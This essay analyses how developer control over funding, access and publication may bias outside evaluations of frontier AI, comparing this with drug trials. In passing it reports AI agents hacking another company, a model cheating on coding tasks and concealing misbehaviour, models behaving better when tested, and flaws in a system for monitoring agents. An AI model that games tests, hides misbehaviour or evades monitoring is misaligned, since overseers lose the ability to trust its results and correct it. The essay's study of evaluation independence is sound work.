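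Evaluators who refuse payment from a developer still need it to give them access. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI, investigated inside OpenAI. According to Mother Jones, they at first had only two days on site, and OpenAI then invited them back twice, for a total of six days.

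Developers can also influence how evaluators run their tests. OpenAI gives evaluators advice on getting the best performance from its models. It also asks those who measure capabilities to include at least one baseline test using Codex, its own software for running agents. This is reasonable, because a model tested with poor tools can look less capable than it is. But an evaluator that follows the advice takes part of its method from the company it is evaluating.

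### Approval before publication

The contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025 give it the right to block evaluators' publications. Evaluators can use their work in research publications only if they first submit it to OpenAI for "review and approval in writing". OpenAI says it checks for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the clause does not limit its reasons for refusing.

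The contracts also define confidential information broadly enough to include the terms of the agreement and whatever the evaluator produces by using unreleased models. Each version of a model counts separately as released or unreleased. If an evaluator tested a model with and without its safeguards, and OpenAI released only the version with them, the results for the other version would remain confidential after the launch.

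Another, more lenient excerpt lifts the restrictions after two years, except on trade secrets, and exempts non-commercial research on generally available versions. OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative, so a particular evaluator's contract may differ.

Evaluators can at least tell readers about such terms. METR's (2026) evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, published in June, began with a note that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post. Most of the published drug trials that Kasenda and colleagues examined did not mention the company's rights over publication.

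SecureBio describes narrower rights for developers. They see its reports in advance and can identify confidential business information for removal, but they cannot remove results for being unfavourable. If SecureBio omits anything, it says whether the omission materially affects its conclusions.

### The METR–Redwood pilot

From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to OpenAI to examine its system for monitoring its own agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. The researchers worked on company devices that never left the premises, and OpenAI employees accompanied them on site.

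The researchers found several vulnerabilities and gave OpenAI a 61-page report. The public received only a broad summary, announced on 22 October. METR and Redwood had agreed to this in advance, and to let OpenAI redact sensitive information from the summary. They could not independently disclose whether OpenAI had made any significant redactions, or what kind. OpenAI told them it had patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

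In other work, METR had told readers more about redactions. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where the report notes it. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, contains a similar statement. Readers still have to trust METR's judgement of what is important, but they know it was free to mention a serious omission.

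The evaluators responded that the pilot was not meant to give the public full transparency about the monitoring system, according to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*. They also expected future evaluations to be more transparent. This is a reasonable defence of a three-week trial, and a full description of the system could help someone evade it. But the limited disclosure also means that the public summary can't serve as an independent check on OpenAI in the way the 61-page report might.

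### The agreements of November 2026

On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Later that month, executives of six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a document at the White House. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), they pledged to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, but the steps were voluntary.

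On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying that the agreements supported its commitments under the White House accord. The table summarises the terms as the newsletter thezvi reports them. "Misaligned" behaviour goes against what the developer intends, and reinforcement learning trains a model by giving it rewards for what it does.

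| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run, but the scope is narrower than it had proposed |
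| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with no public results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models, including during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some findings |

Apollo has described its terms in the most detail. OpenAI can ask it to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but cannot request redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property.

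The ban on hiding unfavourable findings is valuable, but it may be hard to apply because a finding can be both embarrassing and sensitive. A description of how a model evaded OpenAI's monitoring would be bad publicity and might also help an attacker. Apollo's right to explain how a redaction affects its conclusions matters most in cases like this.

Under a separate rule, Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentioned that a monitoring tool was switched off for a week, Apollo would need OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent evidence, such as the tool's logs. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but it couldn't report what the engineer said.

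OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo can speak to, although Apollo can suggest people. If anyone else approaches the assessors, they have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. Mother Jones adds that OpenAI in many cases approves each member of the assessors' teams. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI over copyright.)

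OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list.

This is clearly less access than an employee has. OpenAI had also recently fired three safety employees, including the technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to take back quietly. thezvi welcomes the agreements as a first step but worries that the firings could make other employees more reluctant to share information with outsiders. thezvi also objects that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

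### Staff, donors and the evaluators' own standard

Evaluators can also have ties to developers that don't appear in any contract. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) examined the AI Evaluator Forum, twelve research organisations that had called for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". He found that staff often move between AI companies, charities and evaluators. For example, the chief executive of Guidelight used to be a policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI. He also argued that billionaires who invest in AI companies fund charities that support the evaluators. He asked how readers would feel if oil companies and their investors had similar links to environmental inspectors.

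Bak-Coleman judged these ties by a test from METR's conflict-of-interest policy, which is whether someone outside METR who knew the full details would have "materially less trust in the assessment". METR's wording concerns conflicts of the staff who work on an assessment, so he is extending it to donors. The extension seems fair, because a donor's investments could matter to a reader as much as an employee's. But his evidence shows only that the ties exist, not that any donor influenced a finding, and he says his argument is about structure and public trust rather than anyone's intentions.

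People involved with the forum responded by pointing him to AEF-1, its standard for independent third-party evaluations. SecureBio, which helped write the standard, says its main requirements are sufficient access, control over methods and analysis, disclosure of conflicts, transparent results and protection of sensitive information. METR and Transluce have also used it.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, then criticised AEF-1. The AEF-1 checklist includes a question about whether evaluation staff "simultaneously" work for the developer or a direct competitor. This does not cover people who have just left the company, recently consulted for it or are discussing a job there. The journal *PNAS*, by comparison, treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

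He gives an example of each. One person who worked on METR's assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with the company, yet the checklist recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. A contributor to METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI, had previously worked there, and the report's checklist did not mention it. A researcher who had consulted for OpenAI later co-wrote Transluce's evaluation of GPT-4o. OpenAI lists the same researcher as a contributor to its own report on that model.

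The first example is a weaker criticism of METR than it sounds, because "No" was the correct answer to the question and METR disclosed the job talks in the disclosure section of its own assessment, which is Bak-Coleman's source for them. AEF-1 also has a general requirement to disclose relevant conflicts, which would cover all three cases. The examples still show that the checklist's question is too narrow. An evaluator who relied on it alone could omit a tie that many medical journals would expect authors to report.

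Another criticism is that AEF-1 rules out financial or organisational control of the assessor by the developer under evaluation, but doesn't expressly rule out control by that developer's rivals. Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire, which is now assessing OpenAI and received an investment from Anthropic in April 2025. He acknowledges that the public announcements don't show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, and AEF-1 would require disclosure of the stake if Anthropic still holds it. Such a stake would be an unusual conflict of interest because it might give Goodfire a reason to be harsh on OpenAI. OpenAI may also have a financial interest in Goodfire, since it reportedly considered buying the company for more than $5 billion, an offer that Goodfire turned down.

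Some evaluators have rules that go further than the checklist. Apollo Research bars anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it. SecureBio has a separate conflict-of-interest policy and discloses its funding and other relevant conflicts.

Bak-Coleman also argues that AEF-1 can't prevent the hope of future access from influencing an evaluation, and that it allows donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The AI Evaluator Forum had already acknowledged part of the first problem in *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a September open letter in which more than 100 signatories called for protection against retaliation and for funding that would continue after an unflattering report. They also wanted embedded evaluators to have the same access as highly privileged employees and no other significant business with the developer. OpenAI's November agreements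 don't provide that access, and Accenture's partnership with Anthropic seems to conflict with the condition on other business. The letter isn't legally binding, so each developer still decides whether to accept its conditions and which evaluators to invite back.

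## Which of these mechanisms appear in AI evaluations

The agreements between developers and evaluators show that developers have many of the same opportunities to influence a study as drug companies do, but only the evaluations themselves can show whether developers use those opportunities.

The evidence is uneven, and some of the best-documented cases come from tests of mathematical ability or popularity, not safety. Incentives also differ between tests, since a developer wants high scores on a test of useful skills and low scores on a test of dangerous ones.

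### Topics that developers leave out

In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues compared what developers and outsiders report about seven topics, including bias, privacy, environmental costs and the working conditions of people who label data. They read 186 reports that developers had released with their models and 248 later sources, 211 of them entirely by third parties. They scored the reporting on each topic from 0 (no evaluation) to 3 (enough detail to understand the result and put it in context).

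Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and third-party evaluations averaged 2.64. The clearest sign that developers sometimes skip questions they could answer is that their reporting on environmental impact declined sharply after the third quarter of 2023. Someone at a for-profit developer told the researchers that the environment had become "a touchy subject" and that companies avoided looking bad by reporting nothing. Another said that companies often run evaluations only when these help sell the product, affect business metrics or are legally required.

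The gap between the averages is probably exaggerated. Reuel and colleagues found third-party papers by searching for evaluations of each topic, so papers that didn't cover a topic were unlikely to be included, whereas a developer's report scored zero for every topic it omitted. The scores measure detail, so they don't show whether developers' findings were more favourable or less accurate than outsiders' findings.

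This is fairly good evidence that developers neglect some topics, much as food companies neglected research on whole diets. But it covers only social impacts. The researchers excluded reports from METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute because these dealt with other risks, such as biological weapons.

For dangerous capabilities, the evidence is mostly about who can choose what to test. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information. For example, OpenAI's November agreement with METR was narrower in scope than METR had proposed. That doesn't show that OpenAI was avoiding an unwelcome result.

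### Versions, time and effort

A drug company can bias a trial by testing a rival's drug at a poorly chosen dose. An AI developer can similarly weaken a safety evaluation by giving evaluators too little time or a version of the model that differs from the one it releases. Weak testing usually helps the developer because evaluators are more likely to miss a dangerous ability.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that evaluators often get days rather than weeks to test a model, and can often only send it questions and read its output. Apollo Research and the UK institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

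Suppose a model completes a dangerous task in 1% of attempts. Evaluators with time for 20 attempts have an 18% chance of seeing at least one success, compared with 87% if they have time for 200. Finding nothing in a short test is therefore weak evidence of safety, just as a small drug trial can miss rare side effects. But more time can also help the developer, because evaluators can repeat a test and discover that an apparent danger was a mistake.

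OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the best example of a mismatch between the tested version of a model and the released one. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK institute's experts needed six hours to find a general way around the safeguards against using the model for hacking. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own campaigns with outside testers had confirmed that the launch version blocked every verified serious case. But the institute could not properly test the final version.

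This is like a company selling a reformulated tablet based on its own trial after independent researchers found a fault in the original. The public had no independent confirmation that the released safeguards worked. The episode is much weaker evidence of bias, because OpenAI may well have fixed the problem, and nothing in Transformer's account shows that OpenAI blocked further testing to hide a flaw.

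### How one scoring choice changes a result

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a result can depend on a single choice in the analysis. METR gives models coding tasks and estimates their 50% time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used more than 100 tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day.

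GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, for example by finding hidden information about the expected answer instead of solving the task. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR then had to decide how to score those attempts.

To see why this matters, suppose a model makes 20 attempts at tasks of each of three lengths:

- On one-hour tasks, it succeeds honestly 16 times, cheats twice and fails twice.
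- On four-hour tasks, it succeeds honestly ten times, cheats six times and fails four times.
- On 16-hour tasks, it succeeds honestly four times, cheats ten times and fails six times.

The time horizon is the task length at which a curve fitted to the success rates crosses 50%. (The example uses a logistic curve, with task length on a logarithmic scale.)

| Treatment of cheating | Success on 1-hour tasks | Success on 4-hour tasks | Success on 16-hour tasks | Time horizon |
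|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 80% | 50% | 20% | 4 hours |
| Leave out | 89% | 71% | 40% | About 10 hours |
| Count as success | 90% | 80% | 70% | About 90 hours |

The model's behaviour is the same in every row. The differences are so large because cheating is most common on the longest tasks, which most affect where the curve crosses 50%. The 90-hour figure is also an extrapolation far beyond the longest task.

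METR's standard rule counts cheating as failure, which gave GPT-5.6 Sol a horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40. Excluding the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400, because METR then had no data for several informative long tasks. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, about 24 times the lowest estimate. METR did not consider any of these estimates robust.

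A developer that could choose the scoring rule after seeing the data could advertise 270 hours to customers and cite 11.3 hours to a regulator. But METR already had a standard rule, published all three estimates, and gave no sign that OpenAI had influenced the scoring. The case therefore shows how much a sponsor could bias the analysis, but not that one did. In the gabapentin trials, by contrast, the company itself used several definitions of which patients to count.

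OpenAI supplied part of the evidence for METR's overall judgement. Because the time horizon was so uncertain, METR relied partly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI. It concluded, perhaps correctly, that the model was not far ahead of its competitors and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement.

### Private tests on a public leaderboard

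A better-documented AI case of selective reporting involves Chatbot Arena, a website where people enter a question, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Its operator, LMArena, uses the votes to score and rank the models. A 20-point lead means users would prefer the higher-ranked model about 53% of the time, and a 100-point lead means about 64%.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that companies could test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the one they released. Between January and March 2025, the researchers identified 27 private versions from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and ten from Google. They found none from academic laboratories.

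Testing many versions can raise the published score because the company may find a better version or pick one that was lucky with the voters. To measure the role of luck, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them.

LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the confidence intervals of the two scores overlapped, so the difference was ordinary statistical noise. This is true but doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that keeps only its best score benefits from that noise. With intervals as wide as those in the experiment (about ±21 points), the best of 27 identical copies would on average score a little over 20 points too high.

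The advantage from luck shrinks as more people vote. LMArena calculated that the advantage would be about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and would disappear as the released model collected new votes. It promised that if a company had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would label the released model's score provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes.

The researchers had suggested a much bigger gain from private testing, but their paper gives inconsistent estimates, about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena argued that the simulated gain depended on how much variation the researchers had assumed between versions. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical reply to the paper, it added that one purpose of a benchmark is to help a company find its best model.

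Choosing the version that does best with these voters is reasonable if it is also the best for other purposes, but readers still see one score where there may have been 27. The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed that the Arena's first public response did not address this point. The provisional label would reduce the effect of luck without revealing the other scores, whereas Singh and colleagues wanted every score published permanently.

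Both sides had an interest in the outcome, because several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its own product. LMArena said that any company could test as many versions as its capacity allowed, and that it had helped Cohere test nine.

The case is strong evidence that companies tested versions whose scores the public never saw, but weaker evidence that this greatly inflated the published scores. The leaderboard measures what users like rather than safety, so the case doesn't show that developers withhold the results of safety tests.

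### Undisclosed funding for a mathematics test

FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems created by Epoch AI, a research institute. When Epoch announced the benchmark in November 2024, it did not disclose that OpenAI had paid for it. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 of the problems, and that the contract barred Epoch from publicly revealing OpenAI's involvement without the company's permission.

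That permission came shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model. According to Fortune (2025), o3 scored just over 25% on the problems, while other leading models had scored less than 2%. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role. Epoch later acknowledged that its contract had never prevented it from telling them that an AI company was the sponsor.

OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath is the clearest AI example of undisclosed sponsorship. OpenAI also had the benchmark's problems and solutions, except for the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch was preparing to hold back. In a reply quoted in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, an Epoch director said that the two organisations had a verbal agreement not to use the material for training.

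A few months later, Gülen (2025) reported in *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25%, independent test says "try 10"* that Epoch's own test of o3 had produced a much lower score, about 10%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have used better supporting software, more computing power or a different subset of the problems, so the gap doesn't prove that OpenAI used the answers.

Epoch AI has since compared how OpenAI's models perform on problems for which OpenAI has the solutions and on problems for which it doesn't. The table combines results from Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. Tier 4 contains the hardest problems.

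| Model and problems | OpenAI has the solutions | Epoch holds the solutions back |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |

If OpenAI had trained its models on the answers, they should have done better on the problems in the middle column. On Tier 4 they did worse on those problems, perhaps because the held-back problems happened to be easier. The ten-point gap in the last row is in the direction that training on the answers would produce, but its confidence interval runs from about −5 to 25 points. These checks are reassuring about the two later models, but they can't settle what happened with o3.

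Ordinary errors in the FrontierMath benchmark may have mattered more than OpenAI's access to it. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that a June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The page now also discloses OpenAI's funding and its exclusive access to part of the benchmark.

Holding back some answers is a useful safeguard for safety tests too. SecureBio keeps some tasks private in each of its evaluations and regularly checks whether models do worse on the private tasks than on the shared ones.

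### Reassuring conclusions

The best evidence of bias in drug research came from cases where authors drew different conclusions from similar data. The closest comparison here for AI is between OpenAI's and the UK institute's conclusions about GPT-5.5's safeguards.

OpenAI emphasised that the launch version blocked every verified serious case, while the institute could not confirm that it was effective. Both statements can be true, because blocking every known attack doesn't show how many unknown ones would work. A reader who saw only OpenAI's statement would probably feel safer than one who saw both. But the two organisations had tested different versions, so the contrast between their statements is much weaker evidence of spin than the two enoxaparin reviews that pooled the same two trials.

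Some evaluators guard against selective summaries. SecureBio publishes its own report or statement alongside the developer's, where disclosure is appropriate, so that nobody takes its findings out of context. This is sensible, but it doesn't show that developers have misrepresented SecureBio's work.

An outside evaluator can also draw a reassuring conclusion from an unfavourable result. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour, but considered it reassuring that these problems had come to light. METR reasoned that if OpenAI could detect and report them, the company would probably also detect more dangerous tendencies, such as systematic attempts to gain power.

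This argument has some merit, because a company that hid such incidents would be more worrying. But catching obvious misbehaviour is limited evidence that a company would catch a model trying harder to hide. METR acknowledged much of this problem, warning that future models might misbehave less visibly because they had learned to evade detection, and that ordinary pre-release tests could not rule this out.

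It would be unfair to attribute METR's optimism to its dependence on OpenAI without comparing its judgment with that of evaluators who don't depend on OpenAI. They would need to judge the same evidence, preferably without knowing which company made the model.

### Unfavourable findings from dependent evaluators

Several of these findings became public even though the evaluators depend on developers. OpenAI gives the UK institute access to its models voluntarily, yet the institute's discovery of the weakness in GPT-5.5's safeguards became public. METR published GPT-5.6 Sol's high rate of cheating after OpenAI's review.

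METR and Redwood Research ran a pilot inside OpenAI and, according to The Straits Times, reported a vulnerability that could have left hundreds of agents' actions unmonitored. The finding appeared even though OpenAI could redact parts of the public summary.

METR said it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the company would review the GPT-5.6 Sol report to check for confidential information, not to approve conclusions about safety. METR said it did not change its conclusions or tone in response to the review. However, OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

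An earlier METR report, on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, carried the same notice about OpenAI's review but concluded, more favourably, that the model was a low-risk improvement on earlier ones. Reports reviewed by the developer can therefore reach favourable or unfavourable conclusions, but two reports are too few to show whether review makes unfavourable ones less common.

Published criticism is also a selected sample. Brundage and colleagues point out that outsiders can rarely tell from public information whether negative findings were softened or withheld. A developer might readily allow a report of a flaw it has already fixed but resist one that would delay a profitable release. The published criticism would look the same whether or not it did this.

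Evaluators may also censor themselves to protect their future access, which would leave no redaction for a reader to notice.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined twelve African evaluation projects and found that evaluators who designed a test without controlling the computing power, funding and model access it needed had at most partial independence. This follows partly from the paper's definition of independence, which includes being able to continue testing without risking access. The finding shows that these evaluators were vulnerable to pressure, but not that their findings were biased.

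### Why these cases do not give a rate

Researchers can't calculate a funding effect from these cases the way they did from large collections of drug trials. GPT-5.5, Llama 4 and FrontierMath attracted attention partly because something had gone wrong, as lawsuits drew attention to rofecoxib and gabapentin. Uneventful evaluations are less likely to become case studies, and suppressed ones may be unknown outside the companies.

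The broader studies don't fill this gap. Reuel and colleagues did not record whether findings were favourable. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* reports a difference in topics, which can't show whether researchers with industry ties reach more favourable conclusions about the same question.

To estimate a rate, researchers would need a list of evaluations chosen without regard to their findings. They could then code the conclusions as drug researchers do, and compare them by who paid and who granted access. If 80% of evaluations that depended on the developer and 60% of the others truly reached favourable conclusions, researchers would need about 80 evaluations in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

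## Where the drug-trial comparison fails for AI

The case for expecting a funding effect in AI evaluations is an argument by analogy. Drug companies have a lot of control over trials of their own products, and those trials tend to favour them. AI developers have similar control over outside evaluations, so those evaluations probably favour developers too. The analogy relies on six assumptions, all of which fit drug trials better than AI evaluations:

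- The sponsor always wants the same kind of result.
- Researchers depend on the sponsor mainly for money.
- There are enough comparable studies to measure an effect.
- The product stays the same.
- Outsiders can't easily repeat the study.
- Secrecy protects only the sponsor.

### Developers don't always want a low score

A drug company nearly always wants a trial to show that its drug works and is safe. A developer's interest in a test of dangerous capabilities is less clear. If a model does well on a hacking test, the developer may have to delay or restrict its release, but customers also learn from the result that the model is good with software. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (Verma and Tkeshelashvili, 2026) describes how Anthropic gave only selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview. The company said it did this because the model was so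 good at finding and exploiting serious software flaws. The restriction reduced the number of possible customers, but Anthropic's explanation was also good publicity.

Evaluators may be biased in the opposite direction, toward finding danger. People who join an evaluator because they worry about AI could be quicker to read an ambiguous result as dangerous, and donors with the same worry might prefer to fund a group that has found something alarming. Like the company in Holman and Bruner's simulation, donors could bias the field without anyone being dishonest, just by funding evaluators whose methods tend to find danger. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes that evaluators get neither a bonus for a favourable result nor extra pay for finding more failures.

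Mixed incentives can also hide a funding effect. Suppose a developer sponsors 200 evaluations and wants a high score in 100 of them and a low score in the rest. Without its influence, half of each group would give a high score. With its influence, 65 in the first group and 35 in the second do. The total is still 100 high scores, so a simple count would show no effect, although the developer's influence changed at least 30 results. The statin trials had the same problem until researchers recorded which company had paid. For AI, researchers would have to record which result the developer wanted, preferably before they saw the actual result.

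In many tests, it is easy to tell which result the developer prefers. A developer wants its safeguards to look effective and its monitoring system to look reliable, just as a drug company wants its drug to look safe. The preferred result is unclear mostly in tests of dangerous capabilities. Even there, a cautious evaluator's bias would cancel out a developer's only by luck, and the developer can refuse access to an evaluator it considers alarmist.

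### Dependence on access

Researchers usually sort drug trials by who paid for them. Doing the same for AI evaluations could misclassify some of the most dependent evaluators, because an evaluator funded by donations would count as independent even if it needed a developer's permission for all its work. In their study of African projects, Adan and colleagues accounted for this by treating charitable grants as resources the evaluator controlled, but computing credits from a provider as only partly under its control.

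Limited access can also affect what evaluators find. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that when METR and Redwood Research investigated the attack on Hugging Face, they could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. The incident was so large that they also had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

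AI evaluators' dependence on companies for access probably strengthens the comparison with drug trials. A charity or a government can replace a company's money, but only OpenAI can grant access to an unreleased OpenAI model. Nejstgaard's review of drug trials gives some reason to think that control matters more than payment. However, drug companies often run and analyse their own trials, while AI evaluators usually do their own testing, so the effect of access alone could be smaller.

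### Too few comparable evaluations

There are far fewer AI evaluations than the thousands of drug trials Cochrane could draw on. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the specialised nonprofits and government institutes have only a few hundred full-time employees working on the most advanced AI. These organisations use different scoring rules and different definitions of a dangerous capability, which makes their results hard to compare. They also work almost entirely under confidential contracts, so outsiders will usually not hear of an evaluation that ended without a public report. In contrast, anyone can look up a registered drug trial, even if the company never published it.

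The small number of developers makes this worse. Evaluations of one company's models probably resemble each other, so each new one adds less information than an evaluation of another company's model would. Suppose 160 evaluations are split equally among five developers, and the correlation between evaluations of the same developer's models is 0.1. Together they would estimate the overall share of favourable conclusions only as precisely as 160 / (1 + 31 × 0.1), or about 39, independent evaluations.

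Researchers could partly avoid this problem by comparing evaluations of the same developer's models under different terms, much as Oostrom compared trials of the same pair of drugs. More evaluations should also become available. An Illinois law passed in 2026 requires large developers to undergo annual outside audits from 2028, according to Kalkar and colleagues. Bias isn't less likely just because there are too few studies to measure it easily.

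### Models that change or recognise a test

A tablet normally has the same ingredients in a trial and in a pharmacy, but an AI model can change while someone is testing it. Brundage and colleagues report that updates during an evaluation can invalidate earlier results, and that providers sometimes switch to a weaker version without notice when their systems are overloaded. Two evaluators could therefore reach different conclusions because they tested different models under the same name, and readers could mistake the difference for a funding effect.

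A model might also behave better when it recognises a test. Suppose it misbehaves in 5% of ordinary tasks but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 80% of tests. Evaluators would then see misbehaviour in only 1% of tests. This would mislead evaluators whoever paid them, so comparing sponsored and independent evaluations would not reveal the error.

But developers control some of these changes. They decide when to update a model, which version to give evaluators and how realistic the test environment is. Frequent updates also make independent checks less useful, because the company may replace the model before anyone completes one. Researchers who want to measure a funding effect can avoid this problem by having all evaluators test the same fixed version at the same time. Brundage and colleagues mention an early tool, stampr-AI, that checks whether the model behind an online service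 has changed.

### Public models that anyone can test

Repeating a test of a publicly released AI model may take only a few days, while repeating a large drug trial takes years and hundreds of patients. Epoch, for example, independently checked OpenAI's FrontierMath score for o3. This is an advantage over drug research because developers have less reason to exaggerate a result if they expect someone to check it.

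The advantage doesn't extend to a developer's internal models and systems. Even public models can be difficult to retest. Brundage and colleagues explain that many evaluations use private questions, specialist expertise or settings that are not fully documented, and small differences in method can change the result. Security researchers may also have to break a developer's terms of use to test its safeguards. A check after release comes too late to influence the decision to release the model.

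If the possibility of an outside check limits bias, the funding effect should be smaller for tests that outsiders can repeat. Outsiders can't repeat most of the evaluations that need a developer's permission.

### Secrecy that protects the public

Patients gained nothing when a company hid a failed antidepressant trial, but some secrecy about AI evaluations is in the public interest. It can keep attackers from learning how to get around safeguards and keep developers from training models on the test answers.

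But a developer can use a legitimate reason for secrecy to hide an illegitimate one, and readers can't tell from a redaction which reason applies. Charnock and colleagues recommend redaction rules much like those in Apollo's agreement with OpenAI. These rules help, but they rely on an evaluator that may want the developer to invite it back.

Drug regulation has a better solution because the FDA receives results that companies don't publish. Kalkar and colleagues propose a similar system for AI, in which regulators would receive an evaluator's full findings and the public would receive a summary.

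### An experiment with pollution auditors

Because of these differences, we can't use ratios from drug research to estimate how biased AI evaluations are. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) offers closer evidence. It reports a randomised experiment, run with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, that changed who chose and paid the auditors and compared their reports with independent measurements. Under the existing system, highly polluting plants had to submit a yearly audit by a private firm that they chose and paid. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees, although a proper audit of a textile factory cost around 40,000. Many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

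The experiment covered 473 plants, mostly textile factories, in 2009 and 2010. The researchers left 240 plants under the existing system and randomly assigned the other 233 to a new one with these features:

- The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund, set at 45,000 rupees in the first year.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges rechecked a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
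- In the second year, the most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the experiment, the researchers also rechecked some plants still under the existing system, without using the results to pay or monitor the auditors. Auditors under that system had reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit for airborne particles, but 59% of the rechecks were above it. Suspiciously, 73% of the auditors' readings were between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the rechecks.

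The next table covers all the pollutants. Its second row is calculated from the paper's regression estimates.

| System | Within the limit according to auditors | Within the limit according to rechecks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants chose and paid the auditor | 84.5% | 55.7% | 28.8 points |
| Random assignment and central payment | 66.9% | 61.5% | 5.4 points |

The new system removed about 81% of the false reports of compliance, a reduction of 23.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 16 to 31).

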